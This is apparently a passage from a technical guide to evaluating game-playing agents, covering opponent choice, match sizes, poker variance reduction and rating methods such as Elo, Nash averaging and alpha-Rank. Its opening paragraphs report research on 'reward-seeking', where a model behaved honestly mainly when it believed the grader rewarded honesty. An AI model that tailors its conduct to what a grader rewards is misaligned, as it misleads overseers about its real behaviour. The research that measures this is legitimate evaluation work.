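Comparing the two columns shows that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. An evaluator who saw only the results for a grader that rewards honesty would conclude that the model had become more honest during training, because the rate at which it broke its promise fell from 24% to 9%.

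The researchers call this tendency reward-seeking. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they distinguish it from reward hacking. A model that reward hacks may have learned a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about a grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. All four checkpoints came from one run, so the experiment can't show how often training produces reward-seeking, and the figures don't apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

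## Choosing opponents and running matches

In a two-player game, the training reward is often just the result of the game, so it can't diverge from what the designers want. But an agent's win rate depends on its opponents, so the evaluator has to choose them carefully.

A fair test of agents against one another has six steps:

1. Choose the opponent pool, and decide how much each opponent counts in any average. Keep some opponents out of development entirely.
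2. Freeze every policy, along with the program that connects it to the game.
3. Let each pair play the same number of games from each side, with the same starting positions or random events.
4. Give both agents the same computing time per move, or report how much each one used.
5. Fix the number of games in advance.
6. Publish the cross-play matrix, with the number of games behind each entry.

### What different opponents reveal

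| Opponents | What they can reveal | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted programs | Basic competence, on a scale that stays the same for years | Progress beyond the point where the agent wins almost every game |
| Old checkpoints from the same run | Whether the agent is still improving, or has forgotten how to beat earlier versions | Weaknesses that the whole run shares |
| Agents from independent runs | Whether the agent's skill works against players with other habits | Weaknesses common to the training method |
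| Specialists in one style of play | Whether that style beats the agent | Styles that nobody thought to include |

An agent's ranking can depend heavily on which opponents it plays. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) used five recipes to train agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. One recipe differed from the baseline only in how often the agent practised against fixed opponents instead of its own earlier versions. Its agents did best against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. The language models won 7.3% of their games against these agents and 14.8% against the baseline's. But when the 20 best trained agents played each other, this recipe's agents finished 17.7th on average.

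The agents had also trained against the random player and the rule-based program as fixed opponents, so only the language models were new to them. The playoff was biased too, because nine of its 20 agents came from a single recipe and so counted heavily in every agent's results. Each recipe also had only one seed. Even so, the comparison shows why an evaluator should report results against outsiders separately from results against similar agents.

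### Opponents kept out of development

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, studied a capture-the-flag game between teams of three boats. The players were Python programs that a language model repeatedly rewrote, keeping the versions that scored well. This isn't reinforcement learning, but it can overfit to its opponents in the same way. The final programs played five opponents used in development and five unseen ones, with 20 games against each. The table shows average win rates over three runs of two methods that used the same language model:

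| Method | Opponents used in development | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.780 | 0.342 |
| FAMOU | 0.743 | 0.617 |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would prefer ShinkaEvolve. Harder opponents can't fully explain its drop of 44 points, because FAMOU faced the same ones and dropped by 13. FAMOU adds its own best programs to the opponent pool as it runs, which may have made its later programs less specialised. It also used more computing power, because the study gave both methods the same number of rewrites but not the same computing budget. All ten opponents were hand-written scripts, so the result doesn't show how either method would do against learned agents or people.

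A match can involve an unfamiliar setup as well as an unfamiliar opponent. In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team of six creatures, and Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VGC-Bench* that there are about $10^{139}$ possible teams. They therefore run a performance test with teams that all the agents trained with, and a generalisation test with teams that none of them trained with.

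They compared agents trained on 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. The table shows how many games out of 100 the one-team agent won against each of the others:

| Opponent's training | Familiar teams | New teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3 teams | 79 | 55 |
| 10 teams | 83 | 34 |
| 30 teams | 92 | 33 |

The one-team agent was easily the best with the team it knew, but it lost about two thirds of its games to the more widely trained agents when both sides used new teams. A single score that mixed familiar and new teams would have hidden this reversal. Training on more teams didn't always help. With new teams, the 30-team agent won 45 of 100 games against the 10-team agent, which is within the range of chance. The test used only four new teams, so the ranking might be different with others.

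### Freezing, swapping sides and counting the cost

When an opponent is frozen, the code around its network must be frozen too. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) run a continuing tournament in which language models play ten games. They updated the harness, the program that describes the game to a model and passes on its moves, for eight models. All eight models' ratings rose, by between 21 and 101 points, while those of 15 unchanged entries moved by between −27 and +19. A gain of 100 points would raise a model's win rate against the same opponent from 50% to about 64%. They therefore treat a model with a new harness as a new entrant.

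An agent's seat can matter as much as its skill. In Ananda Kumar's card game, the player who moved first won 63.4% of 612,500 games. If two equally good agents never swapped seats, the one moving first would win about 63% of the games and seem stronger. Alternating seats removes this advantage from the total, but the evaluator should also report the results for each seat separately. The card-game agents had always moved first in training, so half of their test games put them in an unfamiliar position.

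In games that include chance, Plomecka and colleagues replay the same random setup with the seats swapped. In a game without chance, such as chess, the evaluator should start games from a range of opening positions. Otherwise, two agents that always choose the move they rate highest will repeat the same game, and the repeats add no information.

Computing time needs the same care, because many agents play better when they can search or reason for longer. Giving agents equal time shows which one uses it better. If each agent plays with its usual settings, readers need to know what it cost to run. In the ten-game tournament, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, cost about 28 cents a turn after adjusting for differences between games, while the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, cost about 7 cents. Someone who needs to run thousands of games might reasonably choose Argon.

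### How many games to play

If an agent wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent games without draws, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near a 50% win rate, this gives:

| Games | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

An agent that wins 53% of 400 games may therefore be no better than its opponent. An evaluator planning a match should first decide the smallest advantage worth detecting. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 780 games if the agent's true win rate is 55%, 4,900 if it is 52%, and 19,600 if it is 51%.

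Very short matches can be almost useless. In preliminary tests by Li, Ge and colleagues, scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). An agent with a 50% chance of winning each game has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three.

Large tournaments, by contrast, can show false differences because they make so many comparisons. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and even if all the agents were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 95% level. One solution is to narrow the field with short matches, then play new, longer ones. Ananda Kumar played 300 games per pair in the first round, 500 in the second and 2,000 among the last 20 agents.

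Stopping a match as soon as one agent seems ahead also creates false winners. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a leaderboard with no real difference between agents. An evaluator who kept checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result declared a difference 61% of the time instead of 5%. Anyone who wants to stop early needs a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to stay valid however often the evaluator checks them.

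### Taking luck out of poker

In poker, luck in the cards can easily outweigh a difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

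Duplicate deals remove some of the luck. The agents play a hand, then play it again with their cards swapped and no memory of the first hand. Suppose agent A wins 210 chips with the better cards, and agent B wins 190 with those same cards. A's average over the two hands is +10 chips, which is a much better guide to the difference in skill than +210 or −190. Some luck remains because the agents make random choices, such as when to bluff, which can make the two hands play out differently.

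AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, corrects for both kinds of luck. It needs an estimate of how much each situation is worth, and the exact probabilities with which at least one of the players chooses its actions. In simplified form,

$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{result} + \sum_k \left(\mathbb{E}[u_k] - u_k\right)$$

Here $k$ runs over the cards dealt and the known player's choices, and $u_k$ is the estimated value of the situation just after each one. $\mathbb{E}[u_k]$ is the average of that estimate over everything that could have happened at that point. The correction lowers the result when luck was good and raises it when luck was bad.

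Suppose an agent has bet 100 chips. It will win 100 if the last card is good, which has a 20% chance, and lose 100 otherwise, so its true expected result is −60. The value estimates are slightly wrong, at +80 after a good card and −90 after a bad one, so their weighted average is −56.

| Last card | Probability | Result | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | +100 | −56 − 80 = −136 | −36 |
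| Bad | 80% | −100 | −56 + 90 = +34 | −66 |

The adjusted results still average −60, but they are 30 chips apart instead of 200. Their variance is about 44 times smaller, so the evaluator needs about 1/44 as many hands for the same precision. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but the average stays correct because each correction averages zero.

The full method also averages over the other cards the known player could have held. Burch and colleagues found that it could cut the number of hands needed in no-limit poker more than tenfold. Researchers later used AIVAT methods to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

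The saving matters even more when every hand costs money. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tested language models at poker, estimates that 5,000 corrected hands gave about the same precision as 150,000 uncorrected ones. At the study's price of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, testing one model would cost $350 to $1,500 instead of $10,500 to $45,000.

Li, Chen and Huang found that AIVAT reduced variance by a median factor of 54 across 15 language-model agents. They also combined it with confidence sequences so that a match could stop early. With a sequence whose guarantee holds only approximately, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach a margin of one big blind. With a sequence designed to give an exact guarantee, they needed only 1.37 times as many, because the width of that sequence also depends on the largest possible payoff, which can be very large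 in no-limit poker. The paper warns that adjusting the value estimates after seeing the results can produce false significance. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the estimates in advance or updating them using only earlier hands.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix contains information that an average loses. This one comes from three of the one-team agents in VGC-Bench. The first learned by "fictitious play", against a random selection of its own past checkpoints. The second did the same after first learning to imitate human players. The third used "double oracle", which chooses past checkpoints in proportions calculated to be hard to beat. Each entry is the number of wins in 100 games for the agent named on the left:

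| | Fictitious play | Imitation, then fictitious play | Double oracle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | – | 83 | 38 | 60.5 |
| Imitation, then fictitious play | 17 | – | 83 | 50 |
| Double oracle | 62 | 17 | – | 39.5 |

Fictitious play has the best average and double oracle has the worst, but double oracle beat fictitious play 62 to 38. The results form a cycle, so no ranking of the three agents is consistent with every result.

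Evaluators can use the same kind of table for control agents, with test conditions in place of opponents. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated wind farm in rounds, each against an adversary that falsified the controller's sensor readings. They then tested every saved controller against every saved adversary, with ordinary sensor noise, and with accurate sensors, using the same five wind conditions each time. The controller from round 6 could no longer cope with ordinary noise, and the one from round 9 did badly even with accurate sensors. Testing each controller only against its latest adversary would have missed both failures.

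### Playing more games where the result is close

Filling a large matrix evenly wastes games on pairs where one agent is obviously stronger. Plomecka and colleagues therefore use an adaptive schedule, which works separately in each of their ten games:

1. Set a target number of games for each pair, with a separate target for each seating order.
2. From time to time, fit a rating to every agent using all the results so far, including those against shared opponents.
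3. For each pair, calculate how confident the fit is about which agent is stronger.
4. Keep the full target while this confidence is 95% or lower, and reduce it as confidence rises. A target of 100 games falls to 78 at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%.
5. Schedule more games for pairs that are below their current target, then repeat. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again.

With 39 models, the schedule used 147,015 games instead of 384,200, or 61.7% fewer. But the paper discloses a counting error in two of the ten types of game, where each side is a team of two copies of the same model. The scheduler recorded each result four times, once for every pairing of players across the teams. This made the results seem more certain than they were, so some matches stopped too early. The other eight types were unaffected and used 61.9% fewer games. If every scheduled pair in the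 two team games had played its full target number of games, the schedule would still have used 53.3% fewer games overall.

To check the rankings, the team replayed the schedule on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other 40 times. Using 24% of the games, the schedule put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% for the same number of games spread evenly. It was less reliable about first place, ranking the full tournament's runner-up first in 77.5% of the replays, though the top two were too close for even the full tournament to rank reliably.

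An adaptive schedule is therefore good for sorting a large field, but agents in a close contest for first place need a separate match against each other. The schedule could also miss some upsets, because the estimate for each pair comes partly from games against other opponents. In a cycle like the Pokémon one, the ratings might look settled before two agents have played each other enough to show that the lower-rated one usually wins.

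### Partners who have never met

The choice of partner in a cooperative game matters as much as the choice of opponent in a competitive one. Two agents that train together can invent a private code, so they may score very well as a pair but fail with anyone who doesn't know it. The team games in the ten-game tournament can't test for this, because each model's partner is a copy of itself.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. But if two pairs each settle on one of the nine at random, a player from one pair will match a player from the other only one time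 in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Players who expect to meet strangers should choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

The same thing happened in Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged about 24 points out of 25 with their training partners. With partners from other runs of the same method, they averaged fewer than 3, because agents from different runs had learned different meanings for the same hints.

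To test for this, the evaluator should train several pairs from different seeds and then swap the partners. The cross-play matrix will have the original pairs' scores on its diagonal and the swapped pairs' scores everywhere else, and the report should list the two averages in separate columns. Agents trained by the same method may still learn similar codes, so the evaluator should also test an agent that will work with people alongside partners trained by other methods, and eventually alongside people.

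## Turning match results into ratings

A cross-play matrix can have hundreds of entries, but most readers want to know which agent is best. A rating method reduces each agent's results to one number. This always loses information, and different methods can rank different agents first.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo devised the most widely used method for rating chess players. It assumes that odds (wins per loss) multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 and B beats C with odds of 3, A should beat C with odds of 6.

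This amounts to giving each agent a strength $\gamma$ and setting the odds that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ to $\gamma_i/\gamma_j$. A rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, $r_i = 400\log_{10}\gamma_i$, so multiplying odds becomes adding rating differences. The chance that $i$ wins is then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

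| Rating difference | Predicted win rate of the stronger agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S - P)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, $P$ is the predicted win rate, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Suppose $K$ is 32 and an agent rated 1500 beats one rated 1700. Its predicted win rate was 24%, so it gains 24 points. If it had lost, its rating would have dropped by only 8 points. If the weaker agent wins 24% of the games, these gains and losses cancel out on average.

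Updating ratings after each game suits human players, because their skill changes. It adds noise when the agents are frozen, since the final ratings depend on the order of the games and never fully converge.

### Fitting all the games at once

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula but treats every strength as fixed. An evaluator fits it by choosing the strengths that make the whole set of results most likely, which means maximising

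$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that at the best fit, each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A simple procedure finds that point:

1. Give every agent a strength of 1.
2. For each agent $i$, calculate a new strength by dividing its total wins by $\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of games between $i$ and $j$.
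3. Repeat step 2 until the strengths, relative to one another, stop changing.
4. Convert them to ratings.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example that the model can't fit, in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The first two results imply rating gaps of 35 and 14 points. Ratings fitted to those two results alone would therefore put A 49 points above C and predict that A beats C only 57% of the time.

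Adding the third result doesn't solve the problem. If each pair plays 100 games, A has 145 wins, B has 97 and C has 58. The first pass gives them strengths of 1.45, 0.97 and 0.58, and further passes settle with A 122 points above B and B 99 points above C:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fit to the first two results | Fit to all three | Fit with ten copies of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
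| B against C | 52% | 52% | 64% | 55% |
| A against C | 90% | 57% | 78% | 62% |

The fit to all three gets A's total right, since 67 and 78 add up to 145, but its prediction for every pair is off by at least 12 points.

The last column shows the results when the pool contains ten identical copies of B and every pair still plays 100 games. The games between A and C are now a small part of each agent's record, so they have little effect on the fit. A's lead over C falls from 221 points to 88, although neither agent has changed. Lanctot and colleagues report a similar prediction of 63% for ten copies. With more copies, the prediction approaches 57%, the same as if A and C had played no games against each other.

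Ratings also need a fixed reference point, because adding 100 to every rating doesn't change any predictions. Plomecka and colleagues set the rating of the weakest language model in their ten-game tournament to zero. When they add models later, they hold the average rating of a group of unchanged models fixed so that the additions don't shift the scale. They also give each of the ten games equal total weight, and resample the results 500 times to compute an uncertainty interval for each rating. An agent that has won every match has no finite best-fitting rating, so many programs add a penalty on extreme ratings.

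### Cycles behind equal ratings

Suppose three agents beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock, each in 99% of games. All three win half their games, so they get the same rating, and the model predicts a 50% chance of winning for every match. A reader who saw only the ratings would think the agents were interchangeable.

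Adding a second copy of Paper makes the ratings worse than uninformative. Scissors now has two opponents it nearly always beats, so its rating rises to about 90 points above Paper's, while Rock's falls to about 90 below. The ratings predict that Scissors will beat Rock 74% of the time, but it wins only 1% of those games.

This intransitivity also occurs among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two AlphaGo variants, one relying on a network that judges positions and the other on a network that proposes moves, with an older Go program called Zen. The position-judging variant beat the move-proposing one 70% of the time, the move-proposing variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the position-judging variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues predicted all three correctly with multidimensional Elo, which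 gives each agent extra numbers to describe which opponents it plays well against.

Even without a cycle, Elo can rank an agent second when it beats every other agent more than half the time, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, A has 102 wins and B has 139, so B gets the higher rating.

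Elo can still be useful despite these failures. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and comparisons of chatbots, and rejected it on every one. Yet in six of the eight, Elo or a closely related method predicted the next game better than methods that can represent cycles.

The amount of data is the main explanation. The data for the board game Renju covered about 5,000 players with about 50 games each, and most pairs had never met. Elo's average prediction error was 0.604, compared with 0.669 for a method that used only each pair's past games (always guessing 50% gives 0.693). In the card game Hearthstone, with 27 competitors and over 4,600 games each, the pairwise method was slightly better, with an error of 0.685 to Elo's 0.690. Someone evaluating a dozen frozen agents can usually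 run hundreds of games per pair, and then has little reason to predict matches from ratings instead of the matrix of pairwise results.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that duplicates would not affect the scores. It scores each agent against a weighted mixture of the pool, with weights that come from the results themselves:

1. Convert each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 99% win rate becomes 4.6 and a 1% win rate becomes −4.6.
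2. Find a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose an agent to play for them.
3. If several mixtures qualify, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

For Rock, Scissors and Paper, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one third and all three score zero. The table shows the calculation after adding the second Paper:

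| Agent | Against Rock | Against Scissors | Against Paper 1 | Against Paper 2 | Plain average | Weight in the mixture | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Paper 1 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Paper 2 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

A plain average puts Scissors first because it counts Paper twice. In the equilibrium mixture, the two Papers share the weight that one Paper had before the copy was added, so Scissors still scores $-4.6 \times \frac{1}{3} + 4.6 \times \frac{1}{6} + 4.6 \times \frac{1}{6} = 0$.

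If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and everyone's score depends only on their games against it. A small change in results can therefore change the scores a lot. In an example adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B and B beats C, each about 82% of the time. If C wins 50.5% of its games against A, the results form a cycle and all three agents score zero. If A wins 50.5% instead, A beats both other agents and B's score falls to about −1.5. A hundred games between A and C aren't enough to distinguish those two cases, so an evaluator should recalculate the scores on resampled results before trusting them.

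Nash averaging can also compare agents across tasks by treating the tasks as opponents. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games, and the equilibrium gave weight to only four of the games. When they added a random player and human scores, it again gave weight to four games, but only one of them was among the original four. Users who care about particular games may not want the weights set this way.

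### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) scores agents by modeling a population of players who switch between them. Everyone starts with the same agent. Occasionally one player tries a different one, and others copy it if it does well. The new agent either spreads to everyone or dies out before another is tried. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that the whole population spends using it.

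The chance that a newcomer takes over is

$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha d}}{1-e^{-\alpha m d}}$$

where $m$ is the size of the population, $d$ is how much better the newcomer does than the agent it challenges, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly players favour the better agent. With 50 players, the chance is 63% if $\alpha d = 1$, 2% if the two agents are equally good, and practically zero if $\alpha d = -1$. The evaluator raises $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. By then, almost any newcomer that beats the current agent will replace it.

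In rock, paper, scissors, the population keeps cycling through the three moves and spends a third of its time on each. The size of the wins makes no difference at high $\alpha$. When Omidshafiei and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium weights became 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, alpha-Rank still gave each move a third.

Duplicates affect the scores. After a second Paper joins the pool, two of Rock's three possible challengers can replace it, but only one of Scissors' three can. The population therefore spends twice as long on Scissors as on Rock, and the shares become 40% for Scissors and 20% each for Rock and the two Papers.

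Omidshafiei and colleagues also ranked 56 checkpoints from the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play. The last checkpoint came first with a share of 39%, and one from 94% of the way through training came second with 22%. One from 86% of the way through came fifth, ahead of several later checkpoints.

Match noise is a problem here too, because getting the winner of a single pairing wrong can change the whole ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound on the number of games that is enough to avoid this. If there are ten agents, and any two differ by at least 10 percentage points in their win rates against each opponent, about 1,800 games per pairing give a 95% chance of recovering the correct ranking. If the smallest difference is 5 points, the bound is four times as large. The bound is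 a guarantee, so fewer games may be enough in practice.

### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which the ranking of agents on each game or task counts as one vote. This avoids the need to put scores from different tasks on the same scale, but it ignores the size of the differences, so beating an opponent by one point counts as much as beating it by fifty.

Voting theorists have worked out which voting rules have which properties, and three properties matter most for evaluation. An agent that beats every other agent head to head should win. Adding near-copies of an agent should not change the ranking. If two separate sets of tasks agree on the best agent, combining them should not change the winner.

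Familiar rules fail at least one of these tests. Borda voting, which awards points for each place, can fail to rank an agent above all its rivals even when it beats each of them head to head. In an invented pentathlon from Lanctot and colleagues, agent C beats each of its two rivals in most events, but Borda ties it with A. Elo also ties them, because A beat the weakest agent more often than C did.

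Maximal lotteries pass all three tests. This rule works much like Nash averaging, but uses the margin of votes between each pair of agents instead of log-odds. It finds a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats, and every agent with weight in that mixture is a winner. To rank the rest, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat. Every task contributes votes, so the rule doesn't drop 50 Atari games as Nash averaging did.

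The best rule for choosing a winner may not be the best for predicting games. Lanctot and colleagues tested several rules on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. They used most of the games to rank the players, then used the rankings to predict the finishing order in the rest. The Copeland rule, which scores players by how many rivals they beat head to head, was the most accurate. It was clearly better than Elo, while Borda was worse than Elo.

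### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two sides with opposed interests. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend protection against duplicates to games with any number of players, whose interests may partly coincide. They suggest treating a chatbot leaderboard as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses the prompt. On an ordinary leaderboard, someone could raise a model's rating by submitting hundreds of similar prompts that suit it. Adding exact copies of a prompt doesn't change deviation ratings.

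The method begins with a joint plan $\sigma$, which gives a probability to each combination of choices. The plan must be a coarse correlated equilibrium, which means that no player would gain on average by ignoring it and always making the same choice. The rating of a choice $a'$ for player $p$ is the average change in that player's payoff from always choosing $a'$ instead of following the plan:

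$$r_p(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\left[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is a combination of all the players' choices, $a_{-p}$ is the part chosen by the other players, and $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff. No rating can be above zero, because at an equilibrium no such change increases the player's payoff.

Many plans may qualify, so the algorithm looks for the one that players would lose the most by leaving. It makes the highest rating as low as possible, keeps the ratings that can go no lower fixed, and repeats this with the remaining ratings until it has rated every choice.

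The table applies five methods to the two small pools from earlier. Without the second Paper, all five would tie Rock, Scissors and Paper.

| Method | A, B, C | Rock, Scissors, Paper 1, Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (rating points) | 0, −122, −221 | −90, 90, 0, 0 |
| Nash averaging (log-odds) | 0, −0.20, −2.20 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Alpha-Rank (share of time) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 20%, 40%, 20%, 20% |
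| Maximal lotteries (weight) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 17%, 17% |
| Deviation ratings (win = 1, loss = −1) | 0, −0.10, −0.80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Bradley-Terry and alpha-Rank both rank Scissors first because of the copy. The same problem can easily arise by accident when a pool contains many checkpoints from one run, or many agents from one recipe, as in the Exploding Kittens playoff. An evaluator who prefers Elo for its simple predictions can reduce the problem by including only one or two checkpoints from each run, or by giving each run the same total weight.

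### Whether cycles shrink as skill rises

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that, in the games people enjoy, cycles occur mostly among weaker agents, which would make Elo more reliable for strong ones. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling at that level. It is widest at middling skill and narrows towards the best play and towards the worst, where players are trying to lose.

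"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the spinning top, where strategies of medium skill beat one another in cycles, can be extremely wide. In Go, two players could each spell out an identifying number by placing stones on their own half of the board, then decide who wins based on the two numbers. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play like this to win, so we can infer little about strong players from the proof.

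Experimental evidence for a narrow top comes from eight small games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying the search depth and seed of standard search programs. They found the equilibrium mixture of each pool, removed the players with weight in it, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. The groups they removed were largest at middling skill and smaller near the top.

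Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar shape among 900 agents from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. But these agents learned by trying to beat earlier agents, and the researchers acknowledge that the shape may partly reflect this training rather than the game itself.

The Go results mentioned in the introduction are hard to reconcile with a broad version of the claim. A superhuman program beats amateurs, amateurs beat a specialist opponent, and the specialist beats the program. The players in this cycle range from far below expert level to above the best humans.

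The experiments could not have found such a cycle, because none of the search programs had learned to defeat a particular player. The boards were also tiny, and on a full-sized board a program can be far better than any human and still far from perfect. The claim may well hold for players trying to play well in general, but the experiments don't show that it holds for an opponent built to beat one agent. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves note that training can produce weak players that beat a chosen target.

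### Opponents missing from the pool

Every method in this section starts from the same matrix, so none can account for an opponent that isn't in it. Suppose the pool contains only a Go program and an amateur, and the program wins 99% of their games. All five methods rank the program first, and more games between the two would only make the evaluator more confident in that ranking. If a specialist then joins the pool, beating the program 99% of the time and losing to the amateur just as often, the matrix becomes the one for Rock, Paper, Scissors. All five methods now rank all three equally, even though the program's parameters haven't changed.

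## Public competitions and matches against people

A developer can leave an opponent that could beat its agent out of its tests because nobody on the team knows that opponent exists. Outside competitions reduce this risk: other people supply the opponents, the organisers fix the rules before play starts, and human players can study the agent and change their strategy. Few public matches have all of these features. In several of the best-known ones, the developer chose the opponents or restricted the game to what its agent could handle.

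### Four formats

| Format | How it works | What a good result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout exhibition | The loser of each short match goes out | The winner can beat a few strong opponents | Luck and the draw matter a lot |
| Round robin | Every entrant plays every other | A ranking of these entrants | It needs many games |
| Anonymous ladder | A matchmaking system finds opponents of similar rating, who don't know they are facing a program | A rating among ordinary players | Nobody can prepare for the agent |
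| Open challenge | Anyone can play the agent, knowing what it is | The agent resists people who look for weaknesses | Most challengers are weak or play only briefly |

A knockout tournament is the least reliable way to rank entrants. Suppose eight agents enter, the draw is random and the better agent always wins. The second-best agent has a 43% chance (3/7) of being in the same half of the draw as the best one, in which case it can't reach the final. Luck also has more effect in short matches. An agent that wins 60% of its games against a rival loses a best-of-three match 35% of the time and a best-of-nine match 27% of the time.

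### OpenAI Five against professionals

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building. OpenAI started with a one-on-one version. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that OpenAI's bot beat several top players in August 2017, one of them by 10–0. Another, Sumail, lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament try to beat it by any means. In more than 1,000 games, the visitors found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to lure the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell.

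OpenAI Five, the version for full teams, trained by self-play over ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists two restrictions on the game. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and the game left out items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written code also made some of the agent's decisions, such as the order in which it bought items.

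| Date | Opponents | Who chose the agent's heroes | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Five players from the top 0.05%, four of them former or current professionals | The agent in games 1 and 2, the audience in game 3 | Won 2, lost 1 |
| August 2018 | Two teams of leading professionals | A third party | Lost 2 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | The agent | Won 2 |

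The first of these events shows how much the choice of heroes can matter. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent estimated its chance of winning at 95% before the first game and 76% before the second. The audience then gave it a deliberately bad line-up for the third game, and its estimate fell to 2.9%.

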